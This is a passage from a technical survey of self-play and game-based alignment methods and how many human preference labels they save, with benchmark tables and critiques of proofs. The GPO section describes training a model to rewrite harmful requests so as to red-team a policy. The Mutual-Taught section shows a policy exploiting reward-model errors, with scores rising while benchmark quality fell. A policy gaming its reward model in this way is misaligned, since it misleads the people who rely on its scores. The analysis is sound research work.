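How much APO's reward model improved the policy depended on the training method. With DPO, replacing the ordinary reward model with APO's raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 68.9% to 74.2%. The loss rate stayed at 14.9%, so the extra wins came from ties. With rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring of several samples, the win rate rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds only with rejection sampling. They report that APO's lead grew with each round, but a variant that kept training the same reward model, instead of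 restarting it from the base model, failed in the third.

Cheng and colleagues say that a golden answer takes much more annotation effort than a comparison, and they expect developers to have far fewer of them, although their own experiment had one for every prompt in the reward model's training set. A developer can reuse golden answers in every round instead of collecting new comparisons to replace outdated ones. If writing an answer costs ten times as much as comparing two, and each round would otherwise need one new comparison per prompt, APO breaks even after ten rounds, twice the five that Llama 2 had.

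GPT-4 can write the golden answers cheaply, but it could also have cheaply compared pairs of the policy's latest answers, which would update the reward model without assuming which answer is better. Cheng and colleagues did not test this alternative, so the experiment can't show whether the game is a better use of GPT-4 than asking it for preference labels.

### A reward model that learns from the policy's progress

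Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, dropped the golden answers. Their method also alternates, but it treats the policy's new answers as the winners of every pair, whereas APO treats them as the losers.

While the reward model is frozen, it ranks the policy's answers to a batch of prompts, and the policy trains on those rankings by DPO. The policy is then frozen while the reward model trains. On a new set of prompts, the reward model learns to score the updated policy's answers higher than those from the policy before the update. The game is cooperative, since neither model gains when the other fails. Nobody labels data during training, though the initial reward model had already been trained on preference data.

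This scheme is circular. The updated policy's answers score well because the policy was trained to raise its score, and the reward model then learns that those answers are better. The new pairs give the reward model examples of a kind of answer it had rarely seen if the policy improved in the way people would want, but they reinforce any error in the reward model that the policy exploited.

Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. They keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the previous policy, and stop training if that win rate is below 60%. They also discard a pair if the later answer scores much worse than the earlier one. But the current reward model determines both the win rates and the discards, so neither safeguard can detect an error that raises the score. Their proof that the two models improve together assumes that the automatic labels are unbiased, so it doesn't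 rule out such errors either.

The assumption failed in one of their own tests. They split 40,000 prompts into four parts and ran four rounds of policy training. The table compares the reward model's rating of each new policy with the policy's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference answers.

| Round | New policy's win rate over the previous one, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 |
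|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy, although its AlpacaEval score had dropped by 4.6 points. Training the reward model on that round's pairs would have taught it to prefer a policy that GPT-4 rated as worse. The 60% threshold stopped the run before this happened, but Shi and colleagues considered this run's first-round win rate when they chose the threshold. They don't show that the same value would work for another model or dataset.

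The method worked well up to that point. In the main experiment, two rounds of policy training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of iterative DPO with a fixed reward model. Retraining the reward model can't explain all of that 7-point lead, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first round, when both methods had used the original reward model. Checkpoint selection may explain some of the early lead.

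A cleaner test used the reward models to train a different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for one round. It reached 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one. Retraining on the earlier policy's progress seems to have improved the reward model, at least as judged by GPT-4. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of a 9-point gain on reasoning, while its score on ordinary chat fell slightly.

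### A partner that writes the prompts

Both of these schemes use a fixed collection of prompts. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained a second language model to write prompts that the first one handles badly. They tested the method, GPO, on safety. The prompt writer $\mu$ rewrites known harmful requests, and the answering policy $\pi$ learns to respond safely:

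$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the probability, according to an automatic classifier, that the answer is safe. The policy is trained to maximise this probability, and the writer is trained to produce prompts that make it low. The writer also earns a diversity reward $R_{\text{div}}$ for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In the experiments, the players took turns, with 200 training steps for the policy and then 400 for the writer. The written algorithm is slightly different and updates both players in each round, each against the other's version from the previous round.

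Without the diversity term, the writer's exact best response would be to always give the prompt with the lowest average safety score, so the policy would train almost entirely on that prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also analyse a version that rewards the entropy of the writer's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, with weight $\gamma$. Write $v(x)$ for the policy's average safety score on a prompt. The writer's best response is then:

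$$\mu(x) \propto e^{-v(x)/\gamma}$$

Suppose the policy's average safety score is 0.2 on one prompt, 0.3 on a second and 0.9 on a third. Without the entropy reward, the writer produces the first prompt every time. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it writes the three prompts 73%, 27% and less than 0.1% of the time, and with $\gamma = 0.5$, 48%, 40% and 12%. A larger $\gamma$ covers more weaknesses but wastes more training on prompts that the policy already handles. The experiments used a different diversity reward, which penalises overlapping wording and similar meaning, but the trade-off is the same.

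The results bear this out. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the policy.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| GPO without the diversity reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| GPO with the diversity reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

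Without the diversity reward, the adversary barely helped, with an advantage on BeaverTails of about three of the 700 prompts. With the reward, unsafe answers fell by more than half on two of the three test sets and by about 40% on the third. But these comparisons measure only safety, and a model can become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues leave helpfulness to future work.

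They also prove that the average of each player's policies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes exact optimisation in every round and doesn't cover the policies from the final round, which the practical algorithm returns.

GPO saves people from collecting prompts, but they still have to compare answers to train the classifier. The classifier then stays fixed while the prompt writer steers the conversation towards unfamiliar requests. This could increase the need for labels, because the classifier may be least reliable on the prompts that earn the writer the most reward.

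### Prompts the policy can learn from

A prompt can produce low scores because the policy answers it badly or because no policy could answer it well. GPO does not reward its prompt writer for favouring the first kind. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by looking for prompts with high *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward any policy could get on the same prompt.

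Nobody knows the best possible reward, so their method, eva, uses the spread of the policy's own scores instead. The policy answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the prompt's value is the highest score minus the lowest. A prompt whose scores range from 0.10 to 0.15 has a value of 0.05, and one whose scores range from 0.2 to 0.8 has a value of 0.6. GPO's writer would favour the first prompt for its low average, while eva favours the second because the policy sometimes succeeds on it and so can learn from it.

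A component called the creator samples prompts in proportion to this value and has a language model rewrite them, for example by adding constraints. The policy then answers the new prompts and trains on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The two steps alternate, but only the policy trains. The creator is a fixed procedure whose output changes because the policy's scores change, so eva doesn't train two models to best-respond to each other.

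Ye, Agarwal and colleagues compared eva's prompts with new ones from UltraFeedback, a collection of mostly human-written prompts. They first trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, for one round on 10,000 prompts. For the second round, they used either eva's rewritten versions of those prompts or 10,000 new ones. The table shows win rates for DPO and three related methods on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

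| Training method | After round 1 | Round 2, eva's prompts | Round 2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

With DPO, the rewritten prompts were as good as new ones, since the 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two prompts out of 500. The rewritten prompts did better with SimPO and ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the DPO results were also close, at 55.4% with eva's rewritten prompts and 55.7% with new ones. The choice of which prompts to rewrite also mattered. When the creator chose them at random, the DPO result on Arena-Hard was 57.5%. When it favoured prompts with a *small* spread, the result was 52.3%, barely above the first round.

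Eva could replace a batch of 10,000 human prompts, but it saved no preference labels, because the same reward model ranked the answers in both arms and neither arm used new human comparisons. The spread of scores is also reliable only if that reward model is accurate. A prompt can show a wide spread because the reward model makes large errors on it, and the creator would then produce more prompts like it. Consistent with this, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues found that eva's gains grew with the quality of the reward model.

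### A partner that revises the answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a partner that sees the policy's answer before giving its own. Economists call a game in which one player commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game. The *leader* $\pi$ answers the prompt. The *follower* $\omega$ sees both the prompt and that answer, and tries to write a better one. Without the KL penalties, the game is:

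$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \omega(y)}\big[P(y \succ z \mid x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the leader's answer and $z$ is the revision, which the follower samples from $\omega(y)$. The leader maximises the chance that people would prefer its answer to the revision, and the follower minimises it. The follower can respond to each answer differently, whereas an ordinary best response has to do well on average against all the partner's answers.

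The difference matters when preferences are circular. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader accounts for these replies and gives A, which loses to its strongest rival 60% of the time, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C. The Nash policy for the same preferences has to randomise, giving A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

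Repeated revision also goes through the whole cycle. If the groups are equally large, any user's favourite answer appears within three attempts, while three independent draws from the Nash policy, which is then uniform, would include it only 70% of the time. Revision has this advantage only if there is a cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues update both players at every step instead of alternating between them. They give the follower a larger step size so that it adapts faster than the leader, which approximates a leader facing a follower that has already found the best response. In the language-model version, a single network plays both parts, so there is no separate partner to freeze. The network acts as the follower when the conversation includes the leader's answer and a request to improve it.

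The human input is a preference dataset collected before training. For the smaller experiment, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from HelpSteer2, which has 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. According to that preference model, the follower's revision beat the leader's answer 60.5% of the time. The leader was about even with a policy trained by an established Nash method, winning 50.3% of comparisons. When the original Qwen model revised the trained leader's answers, its revisions won only 36.2% of the time, so the ability to revise had to come from training.

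The 60.5% is hard to interpret because the judge in these comparisons is the same preference model that supplied the training signal, and the follower may have learned that model's preferences. In a larger experiment that offers a better check, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They then tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

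| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Trained follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |
| DPO from the same starting model | 33.4% | 75.2% |

Revision raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points and lowered instruction-following by about as much. The starting model also followed instructions less well when asked to revise, scoring 59.9% on IFEval, and Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be the cause. A follower that writes more attractive answers but ignores more of the user's instructions is a doubtful improvement, and the judge's preferences alone would not have shown the drop in instruction-following.

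### A pool of models

Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, had pools of four to nine models compete in duels. In each duel, two models answer the same instruction and the remaining models score both answers from 1 to 10. Scores count for more when they come from models with better reputations from earlier duels. These peer scores replace human preference labels.

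The leader in this game is a bandit algorithm rather than a language model. Bandit algorithms are a standard method for learning, from repeated trials, which of several options gives the highest reward. This one chooses the instructions, and its reward is higher when an instruction is difficult but manageable and when the gap between the two scores is close to a target. The target gap starts large and shrinks during training, so the winners are clear in early duels and harder to distinguish later.

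Each of the eight rounds has 64 duels between models that stay fixed for the round. The leader then updates its weights and every model trains. In the DPO version, each model learns from the winning and losing answers in every duel, including those it took no part in. No model trains towards a best response to a particular frozen opponent. The models all update together, although Hahn and colleagues describe the exchange between the leader and the pool as alternating.

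They compared their method with the earlier Sparta Alignment, which uses the same kind of duels but picks instructions at random and trains only with DPO. They also ran a version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. The table shows average scores over 12 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pool | Sparta Alignment, DPO | Adaptive leader, DPO | Adaptive leader, GRPO |
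|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight academic research models | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| Four general-purpose models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

Hahn and colleagues report a headline gain of up to 7.4% over Sparta, but this is for the GRPO version of their method, so it combines the effect of the leader with the effect of a different training algorithm. When both methods use DPO, the first two pools gain 4.6% and 1.3%, and the third does slightly worse. Even these differences don't isolate the leader's effect, because the new method also changes how models meet their opponents.

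On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the leader's weights stayed nearly uniform through the first five of the eight rounds in the pool of specialised models. By the last round, the five instructions with the highest weights had about 1.6 times the average weight. For most of training, the leader therefore chose instructions almost as randomly as Sparta does, which makes it hard to attribute much of the improvement on that benchmark to the adaptive choice.

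Opponent selection may matter more. The method first matches a model with opponents whose reputations are far from its own, and later with ones closer to its level. Hahn and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and report that matching by reputation improved results. They also found that, around the middle of training, other models faced the eventual top performer less than half as often as under uniform matching. They attribute this to the leader avoiding duels that no other model could win. A simpler explanation is that the matching rule steers models away from an opponent far ahead of them as training goes on.

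The duels need no human comparisons, but the peer judges are language models that may make the same mistakes, and their agreement can make a wrong label look reliable. Several of the benchmarks have answers that can be checked with a program or a key, so the gains there don't depend on the peer judges' judgements. On AlpacaEval, which Hahn and colleagues scored with a separate reward model, the GRPO version beat Sparta only narrowly in two pools, by 7.82 to 7.53 and 7.14 to 7.11, and lost in the third by 5.21 to 6.27. So far, peer judgement has produced its clearest gains on tasks where developers could have checked the answers without human preference labels.

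## Counting human labels in self-play and in iterative preference learning

To measure how much human labelling a training method saves, a developer has to compare it with another method that reaches the same quality and count everything that people contributed to each. A training run that uses no human labels hasn't necessarily saved any, because the resulting model may be worse than one trained on human labels.

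### What counts as a saved label

A label is *saved* if iterative preference learning would have needed it to reach a given quality and the game did not. For a quality level $q$, such as a 60% win rate over the starting model, the number of saved labels is:

$$S(q) = N_{\text{iter}}(q) - N_{\text{game}}(q)$$

Each $N$ counts all the human preference labels that a method uses to reach $q$, including those used to train its judge. Suppose iterative learning collects 20,000 labels a round, and a game uses a judge trained on 25,000. If the game's final policy is as good as the one iterative learning produces after five rounds, the game has saved 75,000 labels. If it is only as good as the policy after two rounds, the game has saved 15,000. If it is only as good as the policy after one round, the game has used 5,000 more labels than iterative learning.

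Claims about these methods often don't distinguish "no new labels" from "no labels". A game needs no new labels if nobody compares answers while it runs, but its judge may have been trained on thousands of comparisons that people made earlier. Those comparisons cost nothing extra for a developer who already owns them. But a developer who wants a model that gives legal advice in Finnish probably has no suitable comparisons and would have to buy them first, so the count should include the judge's labels.

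Demonstrations and judgements by language models each need a separate count. Writing a good answer takes longer than choosing between two. Language models can replace human labels at a cent or two per judgement, but a developer can also use the same model as the annotator in ordinary iterative DPO, without any game, so the game's benefit is only what it adds to that baseline.

### The human input to each scheme

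The table applies this count to the main schemes described so far and to three others. Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO) and Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) both start from a small set of labels, the *seed*, and use the policy to label the rest of its training data. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses a strong language model to rate the policy's answers.

| Scheme | Demonstrations | Seed labels | Labels inside the judge | Machine judgements | Human labels for evaluation |
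|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (iterative preference learning) | 27,540, for the starting model | None | 1,418,091 from people | Reward-model scores | Test pairs for the reward model |
| SPIN | 50,000, written by OpenAI models | None | No judge | None | None new |
| APO | About 20,000, mostly written by GPT-4 | None | 20,000 from people | Reward-model rankings | Test pairs for the reward model |
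| Mutual-Taught | None | None | An earlier preference dataset | Reward-model rankings | None new |
| Stackelberg learning, smaller experiment | None | None | 11,826 human-annotated dialogues | Preference-model scores | None new |
| Duels in a pool of models | None | None | None | Peer scores in 512 duels | None new |
| SSAPO and SPA, with Mistral-7B | None | 2,000, from GPT-4's ratings | Only the seed | The policy's own labels for 58,000 prompts | None new |
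| DNO, 2026 replication | About 64,000, written by GPT-4o | None | None bought for the run | About 64,000 ratings of six answers each | None new |

Except for Llama 2, the table leaves out the training that produced each starting model. It also leaves out the human labels used to tune commercial models such as GPT-4. OpenAI collected those labels once, and using GPT-4 as a judge doesn't require collecting more.

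Most of the game schemes in the table need fewer human labels because they use a language model where iterative preference learning would use a person. SPIN is an exception, but its comparison with DPO tested only how well it replaces GPT-4's labels.

### SSAPO: a policy against a shifted copy of its own labels

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim about saving labels. They report in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* that SSAPO reaches strong results with 2,000 human labels, about a thirtieth of the usual number.

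Training starts with ordinary DPO on the seed. The resulting policy can act as a judge, because DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, the log ratio in its loss multiplied by $\beta$. Each later round then has four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each new prompt, and the answer with the higher implicit reward becomes the winner.
2. For every labelled pair, the algorithm calculates the gap $g$, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.
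3. An opponent, the follower, shifts these gaps in the way that hurts the policy most, within a fixed limit.
4. The policy trains on the pairs, with an adjustment for the follower's shift.

The follower stands for mistakes in the policy's own labels. Write $\hat{\alpha}_\pi$ for the distribution of gaps that policy $\pi$ produces on the labelled pairs, and $\alpha$ for the follower's shifted version. The game is:

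$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\alpha:\; W_1(\alpha,\,\hat{\alpha}_\pi)\,\le\,\epsilon}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \alpha}\big[\log \sigma(g)\big]$$

The expectation is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so the policy maximizes it by making the labels more probable, and the follower minimizes it by making them less probable. $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the gaps must move to turn one distribution into the other. Within the limit $\epsilon$ on this distance, the follower can move every gap a little or a few gaps a long way.

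Flipping a label changes its gap from $g$ to $-g$, a distance of $2g$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the default Chu and colleagues recommend, the follower can therefore flip 0.5% of the labels if every gap is 1, or 3.6% if every gap is 0.139, as in the earlier DPO example. A policy that labels its own answers could easily be wrong more often than that, since even people working alone disagreed with about a fifth of the verified Skywork labels.

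There is a more basic difficulty with the game. Chu and colleagues cite a known result for the case where the gaps can take any value:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \alpha}\big[\log \sigma(g)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(g_i) - \epsilon$$

The follower's best attack lowers every policy's score by the same amount, $\epsilon$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the exact solution of the game is the policy that plain DPO would find on the same labels. Chu and colleagues consider this case too restrictive, because real training pipelines confine the gaps to a limited range. With such a limit, the attack can lower some policies' scores more than others, which can change which policy scores highest.

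In practice, they approximate the loss curve with six straight lines and solve for the worst shift numerically, 100 pairs at a time. The solution gives each pair a weight on every line. The written algorithm then multiplies each pair's loss by the sum of its weights, but a constraint fixes that sum at 1. If the code followed the written algorithm exactly, the policy would again train on the ordinary DPO loss. They also mention an optional penalty that pulls each gap towards its worst-case value, which could explain why the follower has an effect in the experiments.

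### What the regret bound guarantees

Chu and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Write $F(\pi, \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \alpha}[\log \sigma(g)]$ for a policy's score when the gaps follow $\alpha$. *Regret* is how far the policy falls short of the best possible score:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \alpha) = \max_{\pi'} F(\pi', \alpha) - F(\pi, \alpha)$$

The theorem states that a policy $\pi^*$ that solves the game has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ for every distribution within $\epsilon$ of its own gaps. It has several conditions:

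- The set of possible policies is compact, which in practice means that the model's parameters stay within some finite bounds.
- An answer's implicit reward changes continuously with the policy.
- $\pi^*$ is an exact solution of the game. For an approximate one, the bound grows by twice the sum of the errors from the straight-line approximation, the grouping and the numerical solver.

The expression that defines the score $F(\pi, \alpha)$ contains $\alpha$ but not $\pi$, so for a fixed distribution of gaps, every policy gets the same score. Every policy then has zero regret, including one trained by plain DPO. Under this definition, the $2\epsilon$ bound holds trivially, and a companion theorem, which claims that DPO's regret grows in proportion to the shift, can't hold. The proofs include a policy in the expectation, so Chu and colleagues presumably meant a different score, but they don't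 define it.

Even a repaired version would only limit the damage from errors of size $\epsilon$. The developer chooses $\epsilon$ without knowing how far the policy's labels are from those people would have given, and finding out would require human labels. The proof that alternating updates converge applies only near a solution and requires the policy's objective to be strongly concave there, which nobody has established for a language model.

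### Scores from 2,000 seed labels

Chu and colleagues ran their experiments on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts with rated answers. They kept the labels for 2,000 prompts and discarded the rest, then had the policy label its own answers to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts over three rounds. Every method in the table starts from the same 2,000 labels.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
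|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the seed only | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO, PairRM as judge | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO, language model as judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the seed only | 20.61% | 18.04% | not given |
| Llama-3-8B, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
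| Llama-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

PairRM is a small pairwise preference model. SPA, by Kim and colleagues, is the method most similar to SSAPO. It also starts from 2,000 labels and judges new answers by their implicit reward, but it has no worst-case opponent. Chu and colleagues took most of the baseline figures from the SPA paper instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences in setup may account for part of SSAPO's lead.

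On AlpacaEval, SSAPO clearly did best with both models, but on MT-Bench its Mistral version scored slightly below the model trained on the seed alone. SPA and SSAPO have higher raw win rates than length-controlled ones, while DPO on the seed has a lower raw rate, which suggests that training on self-labelled pairs made the answers longer.

The follower seems to account for a minority of the gain. When Chu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to zero, which leaves plain DPO on self-labelled pairs, Mistral still reached 19.76%. This is 10.7 points above DPO on the seed, compared with 15.4 for SSAPO. The remaining difference may not be reliable, because the scores changed a lot with settings that should hardly matter. Using seven straight lines instead of six lowered the score from 23.20% to 19.05%. In the test of group sizes, the default of 100 gave 13.70%, far below the main result.

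Chu and colleagues also tested label noise by flipping a quarter of the seed labels and training again. Mistral's length-controlled score fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, but Llama's unexpectedly rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the noise kept the model from overfitting a small seed. But if wrong labels can add 10 points, the benchmark score may depend little on how well the model learned the preferences in the seed. Large variation between training runs could also explain the rise.

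A simpler problem with the claim about human labels is that the seed labels did not come from people. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Chu and colleagues call the seed human-labelled, but their experiment had no human preference labels to count. It shows that a model can do well on AlpacaEval with 2,000 of GPT-4's labels. Human labels are noisier, so 2,000 of them might not work as well.

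The one-thirtieth figure also doesn't measure saved labels as defined above. Chu and colleagues compare SSAPO with Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained on the full set of labels, which scored 11.75%. Zephyr was trained on a fixed set of answers from other models, with no new labels as the policy changed. Iterative preference learning collects new labels on the policy's latest answers. None of the baselines had such labels from the source that supplied the seed, so the experiment can't show how many of them SSAPO would replace.

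Self-labelling takes little compute. For every 10,000 prompts, four A800 graphics processors took about 15 minutes to generate the answers, 30 to judge them, 40 to do the worst-case calculation and an hour to train the model, or about 14 hours for all 58,000 prompts. Human labels for the same prompts would cost \$29,000 at \$0.50 each, so a developer with little money might reasonably accept a modest loss of quality.

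### Direct Nash Optimization: a language model as the annotator

Rosset and colleagues proposed DNO in 2024 as a way to approximate a Nash policy. In its theoretical form, it is a penalised best response to a frozen partner, with the same checkpoint $\pi_t$ as both partner and reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}{\eta}\right)$$

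Here $\eta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The practical version uses a language model's ratings to estimate which answers are better. In the original work, GPT-4 Turbo provided the ratings and also wrote its own answer to each prompt, which was compared with the policy's answers.

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version from its published description and tested it on two other models. They ran the experiments in 2024, so the models are now old, but the work separates the parts of the method more clearly than a single headline score could. Each of the three rounds used a third of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts:

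1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o, the teacher, writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4o rates all six together on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. An answer rated at least 5 becomes a winner, and any answer rated at least two points lower becomes a loser to it. If one of the policy's answers beats the teacher's, a one-point difference is enough.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the checkpoint from the start of the round as the reference. The training data also includes some pairs from earlier rounds.

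The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71% | 6.77% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback's existing labels | 37.02% | 7.05% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.01% | 9.94% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57% | 13.62% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32% | 18.44% |
| DNO, round 3, with an open-weight model as annotator | 40.13% | 16.30% |

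The gains are large, and most of them remain when the annotator is a model that anyone can download. As Tsai and colleagues point out, practical DNO is a form of iterative DPO that constructs its pairs in a particular way. Like iterative preference learning, it needs new judgements on the policy's latest answers every round, so the game itself doesn't save labels. DNO gets these judgements from GPT-4o. Human annotators doing the same work would have to read and rate six answers for each of 64,000 prompts. Even a single comparison per prompt would cost about \$32,000 at \$0.50 each.

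The run made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write answers and half to rate them. In separate runs with Llama, the full method scored 43.90%, which is 12.2 points above the starting model. Without GPT-4o's answers, it scored 36.97%, a gain of 5.3 points. More than half of the full method's gain therefore depended on GPT-4o's answers as well as its ratings. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with people would need them to write answers as well as rate them, and writing 64,000 good answers would cost far more than comparing them.

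The ratings also directly test the assumption behind SPIN and APO's golden answers, that the demonstration always beats the policy's answer. In the first round, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 4.86 and Llama's 3.28. By the third, Llama's average was 0.26 points higher than the teacher's. Llama's answer then beat the teacher's in 7,602 training pairs and lost in 6,057, though the count favours Llama, which had five answers to the teacher's one and a lower threshold for winning. When Tsai and colleagues marked the teacher's answer as the winner every time, the final score fell from 43.90% to 35.17%. Judging each pair therefore added almost 9 points, but it requires a judge, which SPIN does without.

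None of these scores shows that people would prefer the trained models. GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, supplied the opposing answers in the benchmark and judged the result. Language models tend to favour writing like their own, so part of the gain may come from the trained models writing more like GPT-4o. The average length of Mistral's answers also rose from 1,375 characters to 7,506, and nobody has checked whether the length correction works for answers that long. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that they trained each version only once. They did not ask people to compare any of the answers.

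### Choosing which pairs to label

While some researchers looked for ways to avoid human labels, others found ways to get more out of each one. If iterative preference learning needs fewer labels, replacing it with a self-play game saves fewer.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, asked which pairs are worth labelling. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples and used the resulting policy to generate eight answers to each new prompt. Annotating all 28 possible pairs of answers would be expensive, so they calculated the gap in implicit reward for each pair and sent only one pair per prompt for labelling.

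Pairs with the smallest gap worked best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gap. A small gap means the policy can't reliably rank the two answers, so the label adds more information. The policy ranked the small-gap pairs correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for the large-gap ones.

They also ranked pairs across all the prompts. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps gave a better model than training on all 20,000, so a developer could have done without a quarter of the labels. Over several rounds, it was better to use more of the budget early.

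Yang and colleagues used a preference model, PairRM, in place of human experts, both to label the pairs and to score the trained models, with GPT-4 as a second check on the scores. This could overstate the advantage of small gaps, because PairRM can pick a winner consistently even when two answers are nearly equal, and people can't. Some small-gap pairs will be near ties like those on which Meta's reward model barely beat chance, and human labels on them would be close to random. Others will be pairs that the policy misjudges but people find easy, and those are the ones worth paying people to label.

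### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward model to choose the pairs of answers. Thirty open-weight language models of different sizes answer each prompt. The reward model predicts a score for every answer and estimates how uncertain that score is. A selection rule picks two answers, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the new labels before the next batch.

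One of their two new rules, DeltaUCB, looks for the pair that could plausibly have the largest difference in quality. Write $r(y)$ for an answer's predicted reward and $u(y)$ for the uncertainty, scaled by a constant. The rule picks the ordered pair that maximises:

$$\sigma\Big(\big[r(y) + u(y)\big] - \big[r(y') - u(y')\big]\Big)$$

Suppose answer A has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, B has 0 and 0.1, and C has 0.2 and 1.0. For A against B, the difference inside the brackets is 1.3, which gives a probability of 79%. For A against C, it is 2.0, which gives 88%. The rule chooses A and C because C might be very bad, even though the predicted gap between A and B is larger. The label then either confirms a large difference or corrects the reward model's estimate for C.

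Melikidze and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms fixed selection rules while using as little as one sixth of the annotated data. It also needs judgements on only two answers per prompt, whereas the original UltraFeedback procedure rates four. The annotator was again a large language model, chosen to make the experiments affordable and repeatable, so this saving is also in machine labels.

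Melikidze and colleagues preferred pairs with large gaps and Yang and colleagues preferred pairs with small ones, but they measured different things. Yang and colleagues used the policy's own implicit reward, so a large gap meant that the policy could already rank the pair. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate model's predictions for answers that mostly came from other models, which the policy might not yet be able to rank. A developer can't assume that either rule identifies the most useful labels in general.

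ActiveUltraFeedback uses the same 30 models throughout, so it builds a training set with fewer labels but doesn't collect labels on a policy's latest answers. A developer who runs several rounds of training might still need labels on those answers.

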